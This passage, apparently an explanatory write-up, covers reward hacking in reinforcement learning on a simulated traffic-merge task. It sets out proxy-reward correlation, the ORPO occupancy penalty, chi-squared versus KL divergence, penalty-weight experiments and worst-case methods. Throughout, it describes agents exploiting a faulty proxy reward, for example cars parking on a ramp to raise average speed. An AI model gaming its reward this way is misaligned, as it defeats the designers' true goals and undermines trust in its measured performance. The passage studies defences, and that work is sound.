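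For any fixed value of $\lambda$, the agent maximises a weighted sum of reward and cost. A constraint can therefore correct a penalty with the wrong weight, but it cannot account for something that neither the reward nor the cost measures. On the merge task, limits on collisions and hard braking would not stop the cars from blocking the ramp, because a parked car breaks neither limit. A limit on waiting time would stop them, but only if the designer thought to include it.

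Very low limits also make the multiplier hard to adjust. At one collision per 75,000 km, a batch of a few hundred 10 km drives would usually contain no collisions, so the program would have almost no data to adjust it with.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers the cost from an evaluator's judgements of the agent's behaviour, so that a designer does not have to write it by hand. The experiments included a driving task, and the evaluator was a script with access to the true cost. A human evaluator would not have that access and could overlook the same hazards as a designer.

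## How does keeping an agent close to a reference policy limit reward hacking?

To regularise an agent towards a reference policy, the designer supplies an example of acceptable driving, such as a policy that imitates IDM drivers, and the training program subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent departs from that example. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so an agent that parks there receives a large penalty even though the designer's reward has no term for ramps. The designer therefore does not need to foresee a blocked ramp, as they would when adding a limit on waiting time.

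Laidlaw and colleagues presented their version of this idea at a 2023 workshop, with tests on a small grid world and an autonomous vehicle task. The later *Correlated Proxies* adds a theory of when such a penalty protects the true reward, what it should measure and how large it should be.

### Correlated and hackable proxies

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they are used to seeing. Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise with a correlation, measured over the situations and actions that the reference policy meets. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. The correlation is

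$$r = \text{the average of } \frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \times \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}$$

where the average runs over single moments of the reference policy's driving. $J$ is the policy's return, which is its average reward per step, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward from moment to moment. Each fraction therefore gives the distance of one moment's reward from its usual level, in standard deviations. If $r$ is above zero, $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy.

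A correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

By this standard, a car fleet that slightly outperforms human drivers is not hacking its reward, even if much better driving is possible. The result also depends on the reference policy, since a fleet that drives badly can still outperform a terrible one.

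An invented version of the merge task, with only three traffic situations, shows how a proxy can be both well correlated and hackable.

| Situation | Share of time under human-like driving | Proxy reward (average speed) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| Traffic is congested | 29.9% | 10 | 10 |
| A car blocks the ramp | 0.1% | 23 | −30 |

Under human-like driving, the correlation $r$ between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.94. The proxy is badly wrong when the ramp is blocked, but that happens so rarely that it hardly affects the correlation. The average proxy and true rewards are both about 17. A policy that always blocks the ramp raises the proxy reward to 23 and lowers the true reward to −30, so the proxy is hackable.

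Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the merge task, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. The same example helps explain the difference. If a policy blocks the ramp 45% of the time, keeps traffic flowing 45% of the time and causes congestion the remaining 10%, the correlation is about −0.55. The rewards are unchanged, but the policy now spends much of its time where they diverge. Pan and colleagues measured whole drives by policies in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured single moments of human-like driving. The correlation can also differ between drive totals and single moments, because a lasting jam affects a whole drive.

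Laidlaw and colleagues ran tests in five environments, which were the merge task, epidemic control, blood-sugar control, a chatbot and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but an agent trained on the proxy without a penalty earned much less true reward than the reference policy did.

A designer who writes a reward by hand normally cannot calculate $r$, because the true reward is unknown. A reward learned from people's ratings is a partial exception. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that $r$ is at least 0.9 if the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward. This result does not show how accurate the learned reward is on behaviour that nobody rated.

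### Where a policy spends its time

The penalty needs a measure of how far the agent has moved from the reference policy. One option is to compare their action distributions, which are the probabilities that each policy gives to each action in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action:

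$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P(s_0{=}s, a_0{=}a) + \gamma P(s_1{=}s, a_1{=}a) + \gamma^2 P(s_2{=}s, a_2{=}a) + \dots\right]$$

$P$ is the probability that the policy is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The shares add up to 1.

Small differences in action probabilities can build up into large differences in occupancy. Suppose a car is standing on a ramp and decides once a second whether to stay. If it stays with probability 0.9 each time, it has a 12% chance of still being there after 20 seconds. With probability 0.5, the chance is about one in a million. The table assumes that the car never stops again once it has set off and that $\gamma$ is 0.99.

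| Chance of staying, each second | Still stopped after 20 seconds | Discounted share of time stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically never | 1% |
| 0.5 | About once in a million | 2% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 50% |

Changing the action probability from 0.5 to 0.1 barely alters the traffic, but changing it from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves the car blocking the ramp for half of the discounted time. A penalty on action probabilities would tend to punish the first change more, because it is 40 percentage points rather than 9, even though the second does more harm.

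Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. A slight increase in the probability of a sharp turn towards the edge is enough to cause a disaster, so an action penalty has to be very strict to prevent it. But a penalty that strict also stops the car from improving on a slow, cautious reference policy. An occupancy penalty can be more lenient because a car that goes over the cliff stays at the bottom, where the reference policy never spends any time.

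Occupancy also has a direct link to reward. The return is the reward for each combination of situation and action, weighted by the policy's share of time there:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward formula, including one that nobody has written down. In the earlier version of their work, Laidlaw and colleagues used this fact to bound the damage from reward hacking. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. This bound holds for any true reward, but it doesn't use the proxy, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement over the reference policy.

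### KL and chi-squared divergence

The sum of absolute differences treats a rise from 1% to 20% in the same way as a rise from 41% to 60%. For reward hacking, the first is much more worrying, because the designer has seen little evidence that the proxy works in a situation that human drivers rarely meet. KL divergence and chi-squared divergence both take this into account:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi \ln\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$$

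Take a car that can only be stopped or moving, and suppose that the agent is stopped 20% of the time.

| Reference policy is stopped | KL | Chi-squared | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.43 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.88 | 39.6 | 6.3 |

When stopping becomes ten times rarer under the reference policy, KL divergence roughly doubles and chi-squared divergence grows elevenfold. KL grows less because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's and the reference policy's action probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. When the ratio rises from 20 to 200, its logarithm rises only from about 3.0 to about 5.3. If the reference policy never stops, both divergences are infinite.

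Laidlaw and colleagues argue that chi-squared divergence prevents hacking better than KL divergence because it rises so sharply with unfamiliar behaviour. Their penalty uses the square root of chi-squared divergence, which makes the contrast smaller. In the example, the square root grows by a factor of 3.3, compared with 2.1 for KL. Chi-squared divergence also has a more basic advantage, which is that it appears in the derivation of how far a proxy can mislead.

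### A lower bound on the true reward

The main result of *Correlated Proxies*, Theorem 5.1, gives a minimum for the change in true reward. For a correlated proxy and any policy $\pi$ that stays within what the reference policy sometimes does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

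The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, which the designer cares about but cannot measure. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, which the simulator reports. Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The last term is a deduction for the risk that the proxy gain is spurious. It grows with the distance between the two policies and shrinks as the correlation $r$ improves, disappearing when the proxy is perfect ($r = 1$).

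The agent cannot maximise the true reward, but it can maximise this minimum. Multiplying the right side by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ does not change which policy is best, and neither does dropping the reference policy's own return, which is the same whatever the agent does. What remains is the training objective:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

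The theory therefore also determines the weight of the penalty. The weight should be 0.8 standard deviations of the proxy when the correlation is 0.6, and about 0.35 standard deviations when it is 0.94.

In the example with three situations, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is about 4.6, so $\lambda$ is about 1.6. A policy that always keeps traffic flowing gains 3.0 in proxy reward and incurs a penalty of 1.0. One that always blocks the ramp gains 6.0 and incurs a penalty of 50. The best policy under this objective keeps traffic flowing about 99.7% of the time and blocks the ramp 0.3% of the time. This is three times as much blocking as under human-like driving, but the true reward still rises from 17.0 to about 19.9.

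On the actual merge task, the weight should be at most 0.0002, the proxy's standard deviation under human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights from that maximum down to a hundredth of it and reported the one with the best true reward, rather than calculating the weight from $r$. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could choose a weight this way in practice, because the true reward is unknown.

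### Why the bound holds

The proof divides the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a part that does not. After both rewards have been rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy,

$$\text{proxy} = r \times \text{true reward} + \text{error}$$

Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and has a variance of $1-r^2$. A new policy earns spurious proxy reward if it spends more time where the error is positive, for example by blocking the ramp.

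The next step limits how much it can earn this way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy shifts the average of any quantity by at most

$$\text{standard deviation under the reference policy} \times \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

We can check this with the stopped car. Let the quantity be 1 when the car is stopped and 0 when it moves. If the reference policy is stopped 1% of the time, the quantity has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.0995. For an agent that is stopped 20% of the time, the square root of chi-squared is about 1.91. Multiplying this by the standard deviation gives 0.19, which is exactly the rise in the average from 0.01 to 0.20.

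The error contributes at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, by the inequality. The rest of the proxy gain is $r$ times the gain in true reward, so dividing by $r$ gives the theorem.

### What the bound does not promise

The theorem requires the reference policy to have some chance of reaching every situation and taking every action that the agent does. Without this condition, the correlation would not constrain the true reward in situations that only the agent reaches. Good driving can also fall outside the reference policy's range. For example, a fleet of trained cars might speed up a merge by opening gaps in a coordinated way that no IDM driver would, and the penalty would discourage this as much as it discourages blocking the ramp.

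The bound also does not always guarantee an improvement in true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a gain in true reward only if the agent achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. The fraction is 44% for a correlation of 0.9, 80% for 0.6 and 95% for 0.3. With a weak proxy, the guarantee therefore applies only if the agent gets close to the largest proxy gain possible for its divergence from the reference policy.

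Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every correlation between 0 and 1 between the proxy and true rewards, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but the lower bound on improvement in true reward is not above zero for any policy. For every such correlation, they also construct a task in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy under the true reward. Knowing the correlation is therefore not enough to tell whether the method will help.

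The reference policy has a bound of zero, so a policy that exactly maximises the bound cannot have a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is already close to the best possible, the trained policy will be too. In practice, PPO finds only an approximate maximum, and the designer has to estimate $r$. If the estimate is too high, the penalty is too weak and the guarantee fails.

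Liu and colleagues later derived a tighter bound as part of a method that plans for the worst reward compatible with the correlation. In the example with three situations, keeping traffic flowing all the time raises the true reward by 3.0. Theorem 5.1 guarantees 2.2 of this, and the tighter bound guarantees 2.8. But the new bound is positive in exactly the same cases as the old one, so it does not confirm an improvement for any additional proxies.

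*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports how often a suitable penalty weight exists on four small grid worlds. On each one, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that hacked the observed reward and a good policy that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above the other two, and repeated this with ten random seeds. With the square root of chi-squared divergence as the penalty and one way of choosing actions, such a weight existed for every seed on one grid world and for none on the other three. With another way of choosing actions, it existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of the seeds on the four grid worlds.

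Some algebra explains these failures. A suitable weight exists only if

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain of the good policy}}{\text{its distance from the reference}} \;>\; \frac{\text{proxy gain of the hack}}{\text{its distance from the reference}}$$

In the three-situation example, the good policy gains about 4.6 points per unit of distance and blocking the ramp gains about 0.2, so a wide range of weights works. If a hack earns very high reward, or the good policy is far from the safe one, any weight strong enough to prevent the hack also keeps the agent from improving.

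The grid-world test compared three finished policies but did not train an agent with the penalty, and such training might have found a compromise between them. The choice of reference policy may also matter. For their own tomato-watering task, Laidlaw and colleagues made the reference by training a policy on the true reward and then having it act at random 10% of the time. A much better policy was therefore close to the reference, and few designers will have such a convenient starting point.

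### Why penalties on actions give no such bound

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on action distributions can provide a comparable guarantee. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other measure in the same family, even if the designer scales the penalty by an increasing function. For each such penalty, there is a task with a correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but worse on the true reward.

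The counterexample works much like the car on the ramp. In one part of the task, the agent starts mostly in a good situation and can slip into a bad one that it never leaves. The proxy ranks the bad situation above the good one. The discount factor is 0.99, and the probability of slipping at each step is 1% under the reference policy and 2% under the rival policy. That difference reduces the share of discounted time the agent spends in the good situation, within this part of the task, from about a half to about a third.

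With a discount factor closer to 1, both probabilities can be even smaller, which makes the action distributions almost identical while the loss of true reward stays nearly the same. So for any penalty formula fixed in advance, there is a task where the penalty is too weak. Action penalties may still work on other tasks, and a designer can still tune the weight for each task.

Developers commonly train chatbots with an action penalty based on the KL divergence between the new model's responses and the original model's. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for chatbots, comparing actions this way is equivalent to comparing occupancy. If a chatbot receives one prompt and gives one response, its action determines the whole outcome, so the two comparisons are the same. For KL divergence, they also agree when each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given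 text. Neither condition holds in traffic, where other drivers behave unpredictably and many different sequences of braking and accelerating can leave a car at the same place on the ramp.

### How ORPO works

The action penalty is easy to calculate because both policies output their action probabilities. Occupancy is harder to compare because the merge task has 50 continuous inputs, so the agent almost never encounters exactly the same situation twice and a program cannot just count visits. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) instead estimates the difference between the policies' occupancies with a second network, the discriminator.

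In each round of training, the agent and the reference policy each complete the same number of drives. The discriminator receives single moments from these drives, each made up of a situation and an action, and learns to tell which policy produced them. Its output is a number $d(s,a)$, which is high for moments typical of the agent and low for moments typical of the reference policy. Training minimises

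$$\text{average over the agent's moments of } \ln(1+e^{-d}) \;+\; \text{average over the reference's moments of } \ln(1+e^{d})$$

A confident wrong guess makes one of these terms large. A perfectly trained discriminator would output

$$d(s,a) = \ln\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

so that $e^{d}$ is the ratio between the two policies' shares of time. If the agent is stopped 20% of the time and the reference policy 1%, the ratio for a stopped car is 20 and $d$ is about 3.0. Given a stopped car from an equal mixture of the two sets of drives, the discriminator would put the chance that it came from the agent at 20 in 21, or about 95%.

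The program then estimates chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the agent's own drives. For the stopped car, this gives 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × (−0.19), or about 3.6, as before.

Next, the program replaces the reward for every moment of the agent's drives:

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\left(e^{d(s,a)}-1\right)$$

In the example, a stopped car loses about $10\lambda$ at each step and a moving car gains about $0.1\lambda$. These amounts come from differentiating the penalty, so they reflect how much the penalty would change if the agent spent slightly more time in each situation.

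Finally, PPO updates the policy as if $R'$ were the ordinary reward. PPO takes later rewards into account, so a car learns to avoid an action that seems normal but tends to leave it standing on the ramp. The new policy has a different occupancy measure, so the old estimates are out of date. The next round therefore starts by collecting new drives from both policies and training the discriminator further. To use KL divergence instead, the program subtracts $\lambda d$ from the reward and keeps the other steps the same.

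The exponential makes the method unstable without safeguards. If $d$ reaches 15 for a single unusual moment, $e^{d}$ exceeds three million. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the discriminator's term in the reward and leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared divergence. Removing the limit made training fail with numerical errors, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect. Updating the policy before the discriminator gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much more variable results in epidemic control.

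ORPO can also be used in reverse when no acceptable reference policy is available. The designer first trains an agent that hacks the reward, then rewards a new agent for keeping its occupancy measure far from the first agent's. Someone must recognise the first agent's behaviour as hacking, and the method does not protect against a different hack.

The theorem assumes that the exact ratio between the occupancy measures is known, but ORPO uses the discriminator's estimate. In blood-sugar control, where Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the true ratio, they found that the estimate closely matched it. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, however, agents trained with ORPO still reached situations that the reference policy never did, where the penalty should have been prohibitive. They think the discriminator was undertrained because it received too few updates in each round. Giving it many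 more updates greatly reduced the time that agents spent in such situations.

Liu and colleagues found no unfamiliar situations in epidemic or blood-sugar control. But they used the discriminator's output to identify such situations, and they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

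## Which form of regularisation works best on the merge task?

The penalty that theory recommends, chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures over both states and actions, works best on the merge task, but only by a small margin. Simpler penalties on actions alone also keep the cars from blocking the ramp and achieve most of the same improvement. The weight of the penalty matters much more than its form, and nobody has a reliable way to choose the weight without knowing the true reward.

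### Six penalties and 300 training runs

The main comparison comes from Laidlaw and colleagues. They recorded simulated cars that followed the IDM and trained the reference policy on those recordings by behavioural cloning. Cloning is closer to practice than using the IDM formula directly, because designers usually have recordings of drivers and no formula. Each agent began training as a copy of the reference policy.

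A penalty could compare the two policies' actions, the states they reach, or their states and actions together. The researchers measured each difference in two ways, with KL divergence and chi-squared divergence, which made six penalties. They tried 13 weights for each KL penalty and seven for each chi-squared penalty, with five random seeds per weight. This took 300 training runs and about three billion simulated steps.

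The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands, at the best weight for each penalty.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Proxy, state-action chi-squared | −1.15 | 0.05 | 84% |
| Proxy, state-action KL | −1.25 | 0.06 | 76% |
| Proxy, action chi-squared | −1.29 | 0.10 | 73% |
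| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | 0.05 | 70% |
| Proxy, state KL | −1.34 | 22.6 | 70% |
| Proxy, state chi-squared | −2.18 | 0.38 | 7% |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | 3.53 | Far below the reference |

The last column shows how far each penalty moves the cars from human-like driving towards the result of training on the true reward. For action KL, the calculation is

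$$\frac{-1.33-(-2.28)}{-0.93-(-2.28)} = \frac{0.95}{1.35} \approx 70\%$$

Training without a penalty lowers the true reward by 55,100 points, about 41 times the whole gap. Action KL, the weaker of the two action penalties, instead raises it by 950 points, and state-action chi-squared adds another 180. A designer who only wants to prevent the blocked ramp could therefore use either kind of penalty, but the choice matters if the designer also wants the cars to do better than human drivers.

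### How firm is the ranking?

State-action chi-squared beats action KL by more than three times the standard deviation of either, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap. Its leads over state-action KL and action chi-squared are less certain. When Laidlaw and colleagues made the limit on the discriminator's reward term ten times looser, the median for state-action chi-squared fell from −1.15 to −1.24. Updating the policy before the discriminator also gave −1.24. Either change removes its lead over state-action KL, so another team with a slightly different program might find no difference between the two.

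The researchers also picked the best weight for each penalty from the same runs they report, which makes every penalty look slightly better than it is. This probably doesn't explain chi-squared's lead, because the KL penalties had nearly twice as many chances to get a lucky result.

The percentages depend on −0.93 being the best achievable score, and it may not be. In the tomato-watering grid world, agents trained on the proxy with a state-action chi-squared penalty earned 9.17, while agents trained directly on the true reward earned 8.54, so PPO had clearly not found the best policy there. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about traffic. In it, PromptPO, a method in which a language model produces the policy, substantially outperformed the best policy that reinforcement learning found within the same budget of simulated steps.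 If the best score on the merge task were −0.6, say, state-action chi-squared would close 67% of the gap and action KL 57%. The order would stay the same, but both would have more room to improve.

### Why penalties on actions are enough here

Action penalties have no general theoretical guarantee, but they work on this task, probably because a car has to act noticeably unlike a human driver to block the ramp. A human-like driver stopped with a free road ahead would accelerate, so a car that blocks the ramp keeps incurring the penalty for as long as it stands there.

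In blood-sugar control, by contrast, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less than the reference policy does. Each dose is nearly normal, so the action penalty is very small. But a simulated patient receives a dose every five minutes for 20 days, or 5,760 doses, compared with 300 steps in a merge drive. The small reductions add up and take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

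On that task, the reference policy scored −72.6 (again in thousands). With the best weights, action KL scored −73.4 and action chi-squared −74.8, so neither improved on the reference policy. State-action chi-squared scored −47.6, which closes 86% of the gap to training on the true reward. The action penalties did prevent the worst outcome, since agents without any penalty scored −599.0, but a weight large enough to prevent the harmful drift also prevented better treatment.

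City driving has both kinds of problem. A car that stays stopped at a green light acts very differently from a human driver, so an action penalty should discourage it. A car that follows others a little too closely, or drifts towards the edge of its lane, resembles the insulin case. The merge task is therefore an easy test of action penalties, and their good results on it may not carry over to every driving fault.

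### Why penalties on states alone do badly

A state-only penalty compares the situations the cars get into, not the actions they take. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their lower bound also holds for this penalty if the rewards depend only on the state. The merge task probably doesn't meet that condition, because both rewards include a term for acceleration, which is the action.

The missing term is small, but a practical problem may matter more. A car waiting briefly for a gap can have the same position and speed as a car that will never move. Their actions differ, because only the waiting car sets off when the road clears. A discriminator that receives only states has to use how much more often cars stand still under the new policy. Preventing the block then requires a heavier penalty, which also discourages harmless changes in speed and spacing.

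The chi-squared results fit this explanation. At the weight where the state-action penalty did best, at least three of the five fleets trained with the state-only penalty scored −42,000 or worse. The next weight up, two and a half times as large, eliminated these catastrophic scores but also nearly all of the improvement over the reference policy. The researchers tested no weights between those two, so an intermediate one might have done better.

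The state-only KL penalty has a respectable median, but its standard deviation of 22.6 means that one of the five fleets almost certainly blocked the ramp. The median of five results does not reveal one or even two such failures. With a weight two and a half times as large, the standard deviation fell to 0.20 and the median was −1.47, or 60% of the gap. This second median is a fairer figure for a designer who must avoid failures.

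State-only penalties did worse on the merge task but gave the two best results of the six in epidemic control, so the merge ranking reflects the task as well as the method.

### Just above the cliff

For all six penalties, the best weight was the smallest, or nearly the smallest, that kept the median fleet from blocking the ramp. The next table shows the median true reward, in thousands, for two of the penalties. It gives each weight as a multiple of 0.0002, the proxy reward's standard deviation under the reference policy.

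| Weight | Correlation for which theory gives this weight | State-action chi-squared | Action chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −60.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −62.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −50.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −1.70 |

(The correlations apply only to the state-action penalty, since the theory does not cover penalties on actions.)

Setting the penalty weight too low is much worse than setting it too high. With the state-action penalty, cars trained at five times the best weight still do better than human drivers, though they close about 32% of the gap instead of 84%. At half the best weight, some runs fail badly. The median is still good, at −1.35, but the standard deviation is 30.28, which is what two blocked ramps in five runs would produce. A designer who trained one fleet at that weight would therefore face roughly a 40%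 risk of a blocked ramp.

KL penalties have the same cliff and a long, gentle slope above it. Action KL scored −45.72 at a weight of 0.0001 and −1.33 at 0.00025. At 0.01, forty times the best weight, it still scored −2.11, slightly better than the reference policy. (KL and chi-squared weights are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.)

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude from their results on all the tasks that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work over a wider range of weights than action penalties. The merge results only partly support this. The state-action chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy's score at four of seven weights, and the action chi-squared penalty did so at two of seven. The state-action and action KL penalties each did so at six of 13.

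### Choosing a weight without the true reward

The researchers chose the weights used in the first table by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't do. The theory's formula for the weight doesn't need the true reward, but it requires a guess at the correlation between the two rewards.

On the merge task, a designer's guess at the correlation can be quite poor without leading to a blocked ramp. Assuming a correlation of 0.87 would give a score of −1.38, and assuming no correlation would give −1.85. Only an assumed correlation well above 0.98 would result in a blocked ramp.

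Assuming the worst is not always safe, however. In blood-sugar control, the state-action chi-squared penalty at its maximum theoretical weight scored −113.3, much worse than the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, an agent under a penalty that strong should do no worse than the reference policy. Errors in the discriminator's estimates are a plausible cause, since a heavy weight magnifies them.

For the state-action chi-squared penalty, a weight of 0.2 standard deviations would be a sensible starting point, although the researchers do not propose one themselves. In the published tables, this weight gave the best result on the merge task, in blood-sugar control and in the tomato grid world, and did about as well as the reference policy in epidemic control. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, particularly when half that weight leads to blocked ramps on the merge task.

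The best weight can depend on the reference policy, and a weight that suits one may work badly with another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the search on the merge task with a reference policy cloned from only a few drives. They compared state and state-action penalties, testing seven weights for each divergence with three seeds per setting, and also used the true reward to choose the best setting. State-action KL with a weight of 0.005 performed best. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that 0.0001 worked best for the same penalty, and their cars closed only about 15% of the gap at 0.005.

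The fifty-fold difference probably has several causes, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used fewer rounds of training and smaller batches. The winning weight was the largest KL weight they tried, so an even larger one might have done better. Their chi-squared weights stopped at 0.0002, the theoretical maximum for the original reference policy. If the new set-up needed heavier penalties in general, that limit put chi-squared at a disadvantage, and KL's win is weak evidence about which divergence is better. They did not test action penalties.

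They also argue that with a poor enough reference policy, no penalty weight gives near-optimal driving, because a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the bad policy and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward. Their remedy is to correct the reward itself.

Liu and colleagues tried a different regulariser on the merge task and chose its strength without the true reward. Before taking the square root of the chi-squared divergence, they subtract the square of the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. An agent therefore pays less for departures from the reference policy that earn a lot of proxy reward. The weight, again in standard deviations of the proxy, is

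$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

where $r$ is the assumed correlation. They trained policies for several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return, meaning the return under the least favourable true reward that the assumed correlation allows. A program can estimate this from the proxy reward and the discriminator.

For the merge task, the procedure selected a correlation of 0.3 and hence a weight of about 3.2, whereas ORPO's formula would give a weight of 0.95 for the same correlation. The new penalty did about as well as ORPO on the true reward, but its advantage was clearer in the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this procedure. Each assumed correlation has its own worst case, and a designer who doesn't know the real correlation can't tell which is relevant. ORPO's scores may also understate how well occupancy penalties can work, because there are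 doubts about its discriminator.

On the merge task, a designer could also choose the penalty weight by watching the cars. They could start with a heavy penalty and reduce it step by step, which would improve the driving until, at some weight, cars began to park on the ramp. They could then go back a step or two and train several fleets at that weight to check it. This relies on a failure that anyone can recognise in a recording, and a subtler fault in a city driving reward might not produce one.

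### When no weight works

Some tasks may have no suitable penalty weight. In the grid-world test from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, often no weight on the chi-squared penalty ranked the good policy first, and KL divergence did no better overall. With one way of choosing actions, KL had a suitable weight for every seed on one grid world and for no seeds on the other three. With the second way, KL had a suitable weight for 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% of seeds on the four grid worlds.

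Even those figures overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the test allowed a different weight for each seed, whereas a designer has to choose one in advance.

The size of the reward for hacking helps explain the failures. In *Rocks and Diamonds*, where no weight worked for any seed, an agent earns 1 point for each diamond it delivers and loses 1 for each rock. If it flips a switch, each rock appears to be worth 10 points.

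Blocking the ramp yields far less reward. However long the cars stay parked, the average speed can't exceed the other drivers' desired speed, and a well-run merge also raises the average speed. Good driving therefore earns a fair share of the hack's reward while staying much closer to the reference policy. The training runs confirm that a suitable weight exists here. At a single weight of 0.00004, the state-action chi-squared penalty gave a median well above the reference policy's score, and the standard deviation of 0.06 is too small for any of the five runs to have ended with a blocked ramp.

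Results also depend on the reference policy, as the tomato-watering task shows. Laidlaw and colleagues derived their reference policy from the true reward and improved on it at every state-action chi-squared weight from 0.0025 to 0.05. The feasibility test used a reference policy trained on a version of the task without the hack, and it rarely found a suitable weight. The cloned IDM policy on the merge task was made without using the true reward, so the merge result is better evidence of what a designer could achieve with recordings of ordinary drivers.

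The grid-world failures are more relevant to driving rewards that a car can collect without limit, for example by circling. A penalty strong enough to stop the circling might also stop the car from improving on its reference policy. Capping the total reward, as CaRL does, should therefore make it easier to find a penalty weight that works.

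## What can be done when nobody knows how the reward is wrong?

ORPO restrains an agent but still trains it on the faulty reward. Researchers have tested two other responses on the merge task. In the first, they assume the worst about the true reward and look for a policy that would still do acceptably. In the second, they use comparisons between pairs of drives to correct the reward. Neither has clearly beaten every simpler method on this task.

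The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* presents ORPO's penalty as a way to provably increase the true reward without access to it. But the proof depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and very different true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy.

### Every reward that fits the correlation

Liu and colleagues therefore train a policy against a set of possible true rewards. A reward belongs to the set if, under the reference policy's driving, it has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy, a given mean and a given standard deviation. Without fixing the mean and standard deviation, the set would include ever larger multiples of the same reward, and the worst case would have no lower limit. The values chosen for these two do not affect which policy is best.

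In the earlier example with three traffic situations, exactly two rewards meet the conditions. One is the original true reward, and some algebra gives the other.

| Situation | Share of time under human-like driving | Proxy reward | Original true reward | The other possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 70% | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Traffic is congested | 29.9% | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
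| A car blocks the ramp | 0.1% | 23 | −30 | 76 |

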